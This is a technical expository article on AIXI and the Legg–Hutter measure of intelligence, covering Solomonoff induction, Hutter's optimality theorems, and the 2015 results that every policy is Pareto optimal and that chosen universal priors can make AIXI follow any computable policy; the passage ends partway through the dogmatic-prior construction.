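# Negative results about the optimality of AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

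## AIXI, the intelligence measure and the optimality claims made for them

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining sequential decision theory, the mathematics of acting well when the odds are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a method for predicting data from an unknown source. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and acts to maximize expected reward across all of them. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter published a related formula that scores any agent's intelligence by its average reward across the same worlds.

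In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter saw "strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". From 2010 on, a series of theorems, some of them with Hutter as co-author, showed that the claims of optimality were trivial, false or relative to an arbitrary choice of computer. Researchers still use the model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) starts from it to develop a new agent that predicts future reward without first modelling the world.

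### Actions, observations and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The *history* $h$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history (or the probability of each action, if the agent randomizes). An *environment* $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The symbol $\mu$ denotes the environment the agent is actually in.

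In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give a toy example in which the environment tosses two fair coins at each step and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it has guessed the number of heads. Always guessing one earns 1/2 per step on average, while always guessing zero or always guessing two earns 1/4.

That environment has no memory. The general setting also allows environments in which an action at step 3 changes what every action does at step 3,000,000. Textbook reinforcement learning usually rules these out by assuming that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action (the Markov property), and often also that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The theory of AIXI assumes neither, because it aims at an agent for all computable environments. As *Value Under Ignorance in Universal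 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, that generality makes objective guarantees of optimality hard to prove. The theory still idealizes the agent as separate from its environment and able to affect it only through its actions. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the dualistic model and points out that real machines are part of the world they act in.

An agent needs a single number to maximize, and a sum of infinitely many rewards may be infinite. So the theory fixes a *discount function*, a list of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on, $\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is then

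$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right],$$

the expected discounted future reward. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps it between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the best value that any policy can attain from $h$ onward.

Which agent scores higher depends on the discount. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 at every step afterwards. By step 100 the explorer has earned a total of 36 and the other agent 90, and the explorer takes the lead only after step 640. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ with $\gamma < 1$, the explorer's value at the start is about 0.21 if $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 0.94 if $\gamma = 0.999$. The other agent's value is 0.9 in both cases.

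How far ahead an agent looks is its *effective horizon*, the number of steps that hold all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the horizon is 59 steps at every time step. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the horizon at step $t$ is $19t$, so an agent at step 100 looks 1,900 steps ahead and an agent at step 1,000,000 looks 19 million ahead. The horizon's length matters because an agent with a long horizon needs long experiments to find out whether an alternative is good.

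### Solomonoff induction

In the easier problem of prediction without actions, an unknown source emits bits, and a predictor must give the probability of the next one. Solomonoff's 1964 solution is based on program length, measured relative to a chosen *reference machine*, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print $x$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

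Now let coin flips write the program. A given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$, so

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}.$$

The inequality holds because the shortest program for $x$ is one term of the sum. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, which formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

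That inequality limits how many errors the predictor can make. Suppose the source is a program of $K$ bits that prints an infinite sequence, and the predictor always guesses the bit to which $M$ gives the higher probability. The probability that $M$ gives to the first $n$ bits is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit in turn. Each time the predictor guesses wrong, the bit that appeared had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves. By the inequality, the product never falls below $2^{-K}$, so the predictor makes at most $K$ errors over the whole sequence (100 for a 100-bit program). A similar bound holds if the source is random with a computable distribution $\mu$. The expected sum, over all time, of the squared gaps between $M$'s probabilities and the true ones is at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ plus a constant, so the gaps shrink to zero.

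The obvious worry is the reference machine. Program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has shown that one universal machine is the right one. For prediction the *invariance theorem* removes the worry. Let $U$ and $U'$ be two universal machines. Because $U'$ is universal, some program $q$ makes it simulate $U$. Put $q$ in front of any program for $U$ and the result runs on $U'$. Therefore

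$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + \ell(q) \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

If the simulator takes 300 bits, changing the machine adds at most 300 bits to the complexity of anything and at most 300 to the bound on errors. This constant can be large, but it is finite and is added only once, however long the sequence is. In this sense, compression and prediction work for any choice of universal machine, as Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

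### AIXI and the intelligence score

Hutter's step was to put environments in the place of strings. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of environment $\nu$, and give $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. (Strictly, Hutter's class is slightly wider than the computable environments, since it also takes in those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Little hangs on the difference.) Any set of starting weights that leaves no computable environment at zero is a *universal prior*. The weighted average of all the environments is the *universal mixture* $\xi$:

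$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. AIXI is a policy that has the highest possible value in this mixture, $\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi$. A policy with the highest expected reward under an agent's own prior is *Bayes-optimal*, and AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a universal prior.

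For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter's formula fits on one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that would turn this series of actions into this series of percepts, past and future, which excludes programs that conflict with the actual past. The bracket in front of it is the reward that the imagined future would bring. AIXI then works backward from the last step to the present, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each step.

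Learning needs no separate rule, because conditioning on the history $h$ updates the weight of each environment. The new weight is the prior weight times the probability the environment gave to the percepts in $h$, rescaled. Suppose two environments have complexities 10 and 13, so the prior odds favor the simpler one by 8 to 1. If the simpler one gives each observed percept probability 1/2 and the other gives each probability 1, the odds are even after three steps and favor the more complex one by 128 to 1 after ten.

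No program can compute AIXI, and Leike proved that no program can converge on its actions, although programs can converge on policies whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. The optimality claims are about how good AIXI would be if someone could run it.

AIXI is also not quite a single agent, because two actions may tie and the weights depend on the reference machine. Hutter mentioned the second point in 2003 but did not pursue it, writing that the model "(slightly) depends on the choice of the universal Turing machine". It was natural to expect the dependence to be slight, given the invariance theorem.

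Legg and Hutter built their measure from the same parts. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^\pi_\nu,$$

its value in each computable environment, counted from the first step, with simple environments weighing most. (The 2007 version does without a discount function and admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Later work uses discounted value.) An agent that acts at random scores low, because it exploits no regularity however plain. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low. It does superbly in one environment of small weight and fails in nearly all the rest. An agent that merely keeps a table of which action has paid off after which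 observation, and mostly repeats the best one, beats both. If it also remembers the previous step it can earn reward for alternating between two actions, which the simpler table cannot represent, and so it scores higher again.

AIXI attains the maximum score on the Legg–Hutter measure. A policy's value is linear in the environment, so the weighted average of its values across environments, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, equals its value in the weighted average of the environments, $V^\pi_\xi$, which AIXI maximizes by definition. The proof is sound but is poor evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because the measure and AIXI were not defined independently. Legg and Hutter themselves say the measure derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the result modestly and accurately: AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every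 environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior that weights the environments.

### What Hutter proved

By the time of Hutter's 2005 book on the theory, AIXI had several optimality theorems besides the maximal score. In 2002, Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. If such a policy existed, it would also have a higher weighted average value, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average, so no such policy exists. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and did not claim that it was sufficient.

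He therefore added a more demanding version, *balanced Pareto optimality*. No rival comes out ahead of AIXI when its gains and losses in each environment are weighted by the prior and added up. Suppose the two policies score differently in only two environments, of complexity 10 and 15. The first weighs 32 times as much as the second, so a rival that gains 0.01 in the simpler environment must lose at least 0.32 in the more complex one. Leike showed that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the maximal Legg–Hutter score.

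The theorem with the most substance concerns learning. Take any policy $\pi$ and any computable environment $\mu$. As the history grows, the value that the mixture predicts for $\pi$ approaches the value that $\pi$ really has:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

AIXI comes to predict the results of its own actions correctly in every computable environment, with no assumption about memory or ergodicity. This is called *on-policy convergence*, and it holds for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor works. The mixture gives the true environment $\mu$ some positive weight $w$, so it never assigns an event less than $w$ times its true probability, and a predictor with that property cannot keep being wrong about what it observes.

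### Why acting is harder than predicting

The qualifier "its own" matters because an agent sees only what follows from the action it took and never learns what other actions would have brought, whereas a sequence predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and a single pull would show which. An agent that always pulls A predicts its rewards perfectly, so on-policy convergence holds from the first step. But if B gives 1, the agent gets only half the reward it could have had, and it never collects any data about B.

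Whether a Bayes-optimal agent tries B depends on its prior. With $\gamma = 0.95$, let $p$ be the probability it gives to the good B. If it stays with A, its value is 0.5. If it tries B once, its value is 1 when B is good and 0.475 when B is bad and it has to go back. Trying B is worth it if $p + 0.475(1-p) > 0.5$, which means $p > 1/21$, or a little under 5%. An agent that starts at 10% tries B at once and learns whether it is good. An agent that starts at 4% never tries B, so its probability stays at 4%. In prediction, the same shift in the prior from 10% to 4% would raise the bound on errors by between one and two, whereas here it lowers the agent's reward at every step if B is good.

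Hutter noted early on that the convergence proof treats the actions as "pure spectators", and that for AIXI's choices to approach the best ones, the mixture would have to be right about the alternative actions as well as the chosen one. He defined a class of "uniform" environments for which that holds, and conceded that some relevant environments lie outside it. He also gave an example in which no bound like Solomonoff's can hold. One action out of a very large number $N$ earns reward 1 at every step, and all the others earn 0. A failed attempt rules out only the action tried, so for any order of trying them, there is an environment in the class in which the agent fails $N-1$ times before it succeeds. The complexity of that environment is only about $\log_2 N$. If it is 20 bits, the agent may make about a million errors, whereas a predictor makes at most about 20 on a sequence that simple.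 Low complexity therefore does not limit an agent's errors as it does a predictor's. Hutter pointed out that no unbiased agent could do better in this example, so the problem is not specific to AIXI.

### Optimality in the limit

A natural retreat is to forgive the errors of youth and ask only that the agent end up acting well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave this idea two exact forms. A policy has *strong asymptotic optimality* in a class of environments if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

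$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the history that the policy itself has produced by step $t$. It has *weak asymptotic optimality* if the same gap vanishes on average over time:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Where chance enters, in the environment or in the policy, both statements must hold with probability 1.

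Because the weak criterion averages the gap in value over time, an agent can meet it without ever ceasing to experiment. In the two-lever example, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a B that gives no reward, an agent could pull A except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it checks B again. Each check lowers its value by 0.025 at that moment, and this loss never shrinks, so the agent lacks strong asymptotic optimality. But the checks become rarer, so the average gap falls to about 0.005 by step 10,000, after 100 checks, and to about 0.0005 by step 1,000,000. The agent therefore satisfies the weak criterion in this environment, and it would also notice if B began to give reward. An agent that eventually stopped checking would meet the strong criterion here, but it would fail both criteria in an otherwise identical environment where B starts giving reward after the checks have stopped.

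In 2003 Hutter claimed that AIXI could "asymptotically learn" every problem of relevance. He limited the claim to relevant problems because he was not sure whether some strange environment might be a counterexample. Lattimore and Hutter recount that his book then made the conjecture precise, stating that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. This was the only claim on the list that AIXI would do well in each environment separately, rather than on average across environments. Laurent Orseau refuted it in 2010.

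### Heaven and hell

Both criteria compare the agent with the policy that is best from the agent's current situation. An example from Hutter's 2003 exposition shows why one might accept this weaker comparison. There are two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and two actions, 0 and 1. In $\mu_0$, an agent whose first action is 0 goes to *heaven*, where it receives reward 1 forever. If its first action is 1, it goes to *hell*, where it receives reward 0 forever. In $\mu_1$, the effects of the two actions are swapped. After the first step, the agent's actions don't affect its reward in either environment.

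Let $p$ be the probability that a policy starts with action 0. Its value is $p$ in $\mu_0$ and $1-p$ in $\mu_1$:

| Policy | Value in $\mu_0$ | Value in $\mu_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start with 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best policy for someone who knows the environment | 1 | 1 |

The two values always add up to 1, so every policy falls at least 0.5 short of the optimum in one of the two environments, and a policy that does not randomize gets a value of 0 in one of them. More computing power or a better learning rule would not help, because the only choice that matters comes before the first observation. If AIXI faced just these two environments, it would pick the action that leads to heaven in the one with the greater weight. The environments are mirror images, so only the choice of reference machine can make one simpler than the other.

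Hell in this example is a *trap*, a low-reward part of an environment that the agent cannot leave. Good evidence can also lead an agent into a trap. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each in turn, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the answer gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, because intelligence lies in making the choices one would expect to succeed, given experience and good prior assumptions. This view of intelligence is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the prior assumptions being good.

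Traps limit the scope of the most encouraging theorem of the early period. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every one of them. He proved that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class. Such a policy exists for ergodic Markov decision processes, at least when the agent does not discount or when its effective horizon grows without limit. None exists for the class of all computable environments, which is the class that defines AIXI, because it contains the mirror-image pair. Legg and Hutter nonetheless took the result to mean that AIXI itself ends up performing optimally wherever a general agent can do so. The theorem does not support that claim, because it covers an agent whose prior is confined from the start to a class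 with a self-optimizing policy, and AIXI's prior ranges over all computable environments.

Hutter responded to the mirror-image pair by changing how errors are counted. He argued that a wrong first action should count as one wrong decision, not as the loss of every later reward, since nobody deserves much blame for a choice made without the information to make it well. Asymptotic optimality counts errors this way. Once the agent is in hell, the best attainable value is 0 and the agent attains it, so the gap is zero from then on. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in the pair of environments above. Lattimore and Hutter noted when they defined the criteria that an agent that walked into a hell it could not escape would count as optimal. They thought the problem unavoidable for any agent that has to learn in an environment where some mistakes are permanent.

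## Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy *dominates* it by doing at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The proof needs no assumption about the environments in the class. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) listed this theorem and one on convergence as "the strongest known results for a completely general purpose agent". In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that ignores everything it observes, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

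### Why no policy dominates AIXI

In symbols, a policy $\pi$ that dominated AIXI, written $\pi^*_\xi$, would satisfy

$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu \;>\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu = V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$. That is impossible, because AIXI has the highest value in the mixture by definition.

The proof works for any positive weights, whether or not they favor simple environments. The weights must be positive because, if the one environment in which $\pi$ did better had weight zero, the two sums would be equal and there would be no contradiction. The theorem therefore covers versions of AIXI with different reference machines, which may take opposite actions from the first step on. So it was clear from the start that Pareto optimality could not single out one policy, but nobody had shown before 2015 that it excludes no policy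 at all.

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) starts instead from axioms about rational preference. It derives that, if no environment offers a value above 1, an agent that satisfies the axioms ranks policies by a weighted sum of their values in each environment. The axioms do not determine the weights either.

### An example with two actions

Take a single choice between actions $a$ and $b$, with these rewards:

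| Environment | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

If the class contains only environments 1 and 2, then $a$ dominates $b$, and anyone who accepts the class has a good reason never to choose $b$. Once the class includes environment 3, $a$ no longer dominates $b$. Randomizing doesn't change this, because an agent that chooses $a$ with probability $p$ has values $p$, $0.4+0.2p$ and $1-p$, so any change in $p$ that raises the value in the first two environments lowers it in the third.

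With prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a Bayes-optimal agent still chooses $a$, since its expected reward is 0.65 for $a$ and 0.35 for $b$. The Pareto criterion does not use these weights, and it does not rule out $b$.

With repeated choices, environment 3 is no longer enough to make the policy "always $b$" Pareto optimal, because another policy can learn from the rewards. Suppose the rewards in the table hold at every step and $\gamma = 0.95$. A policy that plays $b$ for $n$ steps and then switches to $a$ for good, unless the latest reward was 1, does as well as "always $b$" in environment 3 and better in the other two. Adding an environment 4 prevents the policy with $n=1$ from dominating "always $b$". Environment 4 gives reward 0 at the first step whatever the agent does. Every later reward is 1 if the agent's second action is $b$ and 0 if it is $a$.

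| Environment | Always $b$ | Rival with $n=1$ | Rival with $n=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The rival with $n=1$ no longer dominates "always $b$", because it switches to $a$ in environment 4 just when $a$ is the wrong choice. But the rival with $n=2$ does dominate it in all four environments. Adding a fifth environment, which gives reward 0 twice before the decisive choice, would prevent this, but the rival with $n=3$ would still dominate. For any finite list of this kind, some rival with a larger $n$ dominates "always $b$". The class of all computable environments contains the whole infinite series, and the general proof consists of finding, for any given rival, an environment in the series that prevents it from dominating.

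### The proof for any policy

Let $\pi$ be any policy, and suppose that another policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates it in a class that contains every computable environment. Assume for now that both policies are deterministic.

The rival must have a strictly higher value in some environment $\rho$. Let $h'$ be a history in $\rho$ at which the two policies first choose different actions and after which the discount weights are not all zero, so some reward still counts toward the value. Such a history exists because otherwise the policies would have the same value in $\rho$. Let $k-1$ be the number of steps in $h'$, so that the policies first differ at step $k$.

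We now build a new environment $\mu$. For the first $k-1$ steps it outputs the percepts recorded in $h'$, whatever the agent does. If the agent takes the action $\pi(h')$ at step $k$, the agent goes to heaven and receives reward 1 from that step on. Any other action leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call such environments the "buddy environments" of $\pi$.

Both policies reach step $k$ in $\mu$ with the same history $h'$, because they choose the same actions until then. They have also earned the same rewards $r'_1,\dots,r'_{k-1}$, which cancel when one value is subtracted from the other:

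$$V^\pi_\mu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\mu = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\left[\left(\sum_{t<k}\gamma_t r'_t + \sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t\cdot 1\right) - \left(\sum_{t<k}\gamma_t r'_t + \sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t\cdot 0\right)\right] = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0.$$

So the rival does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is computable, it belongs to the class, and any positive gap there is enough to show that the rival does not dominate $\pi$. With $\gamma=0.95$ the gap is $0.95^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the step at which the policies first differ. This is 1 for $k=1$, 0.95 for $k=2$ (the case of environment 4 above) and about 0.006 for $k=100$.

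The replay is needed because $\pi$ may behave sensibly in most situations and foolishly only after one particular history, so an environment that rewards the foolish choice must first bring both policies to that point. Hutter proved that AIXI with discounted rewards also satisfies a stronger form of Pareto optimality, in which no policy dominates it from any history onward. Every other policy has this property too, because a buddy environment can begin by replaying whatever the agent has already seen.

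### Why the environment is always computable

The environment $\mu$ is computable even when $\pi$ is not, as with AIXI, because $\mu$ rewards only one choice. A program for $\mu$ can simply include the percepts in $h'$, the number $k$ and the name of a single action, all of which are finite data. If there are two actions, there are two candidate programs, one of which rewards $a$ at step $k$ and the other $b$, and both are in the class. Perhaps nobody can work out which of them is the buddy of $\pi$, but the proof only requires that it exists.

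The program also needs very little memory. It uses $k$ states to track its place in the replay and two more to record whether the agent is in heaven or hell. Leike and Hutter point out that $\mu$ is therefore a finite-state POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends on a hidden state and the latest action). So every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all finite-state POMDPs. Replacing the class of all computable environments, which might seem too broad, with this much smaller one therefore does not save the criterion.

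The rewards do not need to be permanent either. Suppose heaven and hell each last only $N$ steps, after which the environment restarts. The agent can then get from any state to any other, making the environment ergodic, so no mistake is permanent. After the restart the rival may do better than $\pi$, but the remaining rewards have a total weight of only $\Gamma_{k+N}$. So $\pi$ stays ahead by at least $(\Gamma_k - 2\Gamma_{k+N})/\Gamma_1$, which is positive for large enough $N$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 14 steps are enough. Assuming ergodicity restores some positive results about learning, but every policy is still Pareto optimal if environments can have hidden states.

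Leike later extended the theorem to policies that randomize, and to any class that contains the environments whose probabilities a program can compute exactly. (The 2015 version required the slightly wider class that Hutter uses.) At the history $h'$ where two randomizing policies first differ, there is some action $\alpha$ that $\pi$ takes with a higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does. The environment replays $h'$ and rewards $\alpha$, which gives $\pi$ an advantage of

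$$\big(\pi(\alpha\mid h') - \tilde\pi(\alpha\mid h')\big)\cdot P(h')\cdot\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1},$$

where $P(h')$ is the probability that the agent's own random choices produce the actions in $h'$. If $\pi$ takes $\alpha$ with probability 0.7 and the rival with 0.5, and they part at step 2 after an action that each had taken with probability 0.5, the advantage is about 0.095.

Leike's proof needs a small correction. In the thesis, the environment's reward depends only on the action at step $k$. But an agent that randomizes may reach step $k$ through different earlier actions, after which the rival may favor $\alpha$ instead, and the two effects can cancel. The formula is right if $\mu$ gives the reward only when all the earlier actions also match $h'$. This adds a finite list of actions to the program, so $\mu$ is still computable and the theorem still holds.

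### Where the criterion still excludes something

The Pareto criterion can rule out policies in classes of environments that restrict what can happen next. In the extreme case of a class with a single environment, a policy is Pareto optimal only if it attains the best possible value.

In the class of two-lever problems where each lever always pays the same amount, a perverse policy might pull each lever once and then stick with the one that paid *less*. If lever A pays 0.9 and lever B pays 0.4, this policy's value with $\gamma=0.95$ is about 0.43. A policy that starts the same way but sticks with the better lever has a value of about 0.88. The second policy dominates the first because it does better whenever the levers pay different amounts and equally well when they pay the same. But the perverse policy becomes Pareto optimal if the class is widened to let the levers' payments change at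 any step. For any rival that departs from the perverse policy, the wider class contains an environment that pays both policies the same until the rival departs. At each step from then on, the lever that the perverse policy would pull pays 1 and the other pays 0. The perverse policy earns the full reward from that point, while the rival loses some of it at the step where it departs, so the rival doesn't dominate.

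The criterion could rule out policies because we assumed that the levers would keep giving the same rewards as before. The class of all computable environments is not restricted in this way. If pressing a button has given a reward of 1 a million times and leaving it alone has given 0 a million times, some computable environment has exactly that history but swaps the two rewards from the next step on. A prior can make this environment very improbable, but Pareto optimality does not depend on how probable each environment is.

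Pareto optimality can fail to exclude any policy even when the class of environments is small. In Hutter's mirror-image pair of heaven-and-hell environments, the values of every policy in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy dominates any other.

Statisticians call a decision rule *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. In a finite class of environments, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, though that prior may give some environments zero weight. So even where this criterion excludes some policies, it shows only that each remaining policy is optimal for some prior. This is a useful check on an agent's coherence, but it doesn't help in choosing the prior.

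### What is left of AIXI's theorem

Pareto optimality is a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but every policy meets it in the class of environments for which AIXI was designed. An agent that repeats its first action forever is Pareto optimal, and so is one that chooses its actions to *minimize* expected reward in AIXI's mixture. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to either of these agents.

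This makes policies incomparable, not equally good, under a criterion that requires an improvement without a single exception. That requirement makes the criterion useless, because one environment is enough to block a comparison, however improbable it is and however little reward is at stake in it. Suppose that two policies first differ at step 1,000, that there are only two possible percepts and that $\gamma = 0.95$. In the buddy environment of one policy, that policy's value then exceeds the other's by about $6\times10^{-23}$. If the history is incompressible, the environment's program needs about 1,000 bits just to list the percepts, so a simplicity prior gives the environment a weight of the order of $2^{-1000}$. Nobody would give up a large gain in ordinary environments to avoid that loss.

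The natural way to fix Pareto optimality is to weigh a policy's gains in some environments against its losses in others. Hutter had already done this with balanced Pareto optimality, but it is equivalent to having a maximal Legg–Hutter score, so it also depends on the weights given to the environments.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the model to quantum information, still introduces the classical agent as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising". AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. Maximizing expected reward under the universal prior does distinguish AIXI from other policies, but this distinction depends on the prior. It therefore matters a great deal which priors count as universal and what an agent might do under the worst of them.

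## Universal priors that make AIXI follow any chosen policy

A universal prior must give every computable environment positive weight, but the weights can otherwise be chosen freely. In 2015, Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct two universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly. Under the *indifference prior*, every policy is Bayes-optimal, so AIXI may do anything. Under the *dogmatic prior*, AIXI follows whichever computable policy the prior's designer chose, as long as that policy is expected to yield a little reward.

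### The indifference prior

This construction applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, whose discount weights are all zero after step $m$. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary reference machine $U$ reads a program $p$ together with the agent's actions, and prints percepts. Now build a second machine $U'$ that expects an extra key $s$ of $m$ bits at the front of every program. Wherever the key has a 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action at that step, and it then runs $p$ on the altered actions:

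$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:t}) = U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \text{xor}\ s).$$

After step $m$, $U'$ passes the actions on unchanged. It is still universal, because a key of $m$ zeros makes it behave exactly like $U$.

All keys have the same length, so they all have the same weight. Take $m=3$ and suppose the agent plays 0, 1, 1. Each of the eight possible keys turns this into a different one of the eight possible action sequences. If the agent plays 1, 0, 0 instead, the keys produce the same eight sequences in a different order. The mixture averages over the keys, so the probability of any series of percepts is the same whatever the agent does. A one-time pad in cryptography works the same way, since adding a random key to a message produces a text that carries no information about the message. Experience doesn't help the agent either. The reward at step 1 may reveal the first bit of the key, but that bit affects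 no later action, and the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Every policy therefore has the same value in this mixture, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. (With more than two actions, $U'$ shifts the action around a cycle instead of flipping it.)

A major drawback of this result is that $U'$ has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so for a lifetime of a million steps every program must start with a million-bit key. If the agent lives longer than $m$ steps, its first $m$ actions still make no difference but its later ones do, and the theorem fails. Leike and Hutter also note that prediction has a similar problem. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the bound on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor does not rule out an error at each of the first $m$ steps. So the indifference prior does not yet show that acting is more sensitive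 to the reference machine than predicting is, although the dogmatic prior does.

### The dogmatic prior

Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. Define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that copies the mixture while the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell at its first departure:

$$\nu_\pi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\begin{cases}\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) & \text{if every action so far agrees with }\pi,\\[2pt] \xi(e_{1:k-1}\,\|\,a_{1:k-1}) & \text{if } a_k \text{ is the first to disagree and } e_k,\dots,e_t \text{ are blank with reward 0},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

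The buddy environments in the Pareto optimality proof rewarded a single action, so they were computable whatever the policy. Here the environment checks every action against $\pi$, so $\pi$ must be computable. If it is, $\nu_\pi$ belongs to Hutter's class because the mixture $\xi$ does.

The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The prior $\xi'$ is universal because an environment with weight $w$ in $\xi$ has weight at least $\varepsilon w/2$ in $\xi'$. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows, and only their ratios affect what the agent does. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of $\nu_\pi$ over the ordinary mixture.

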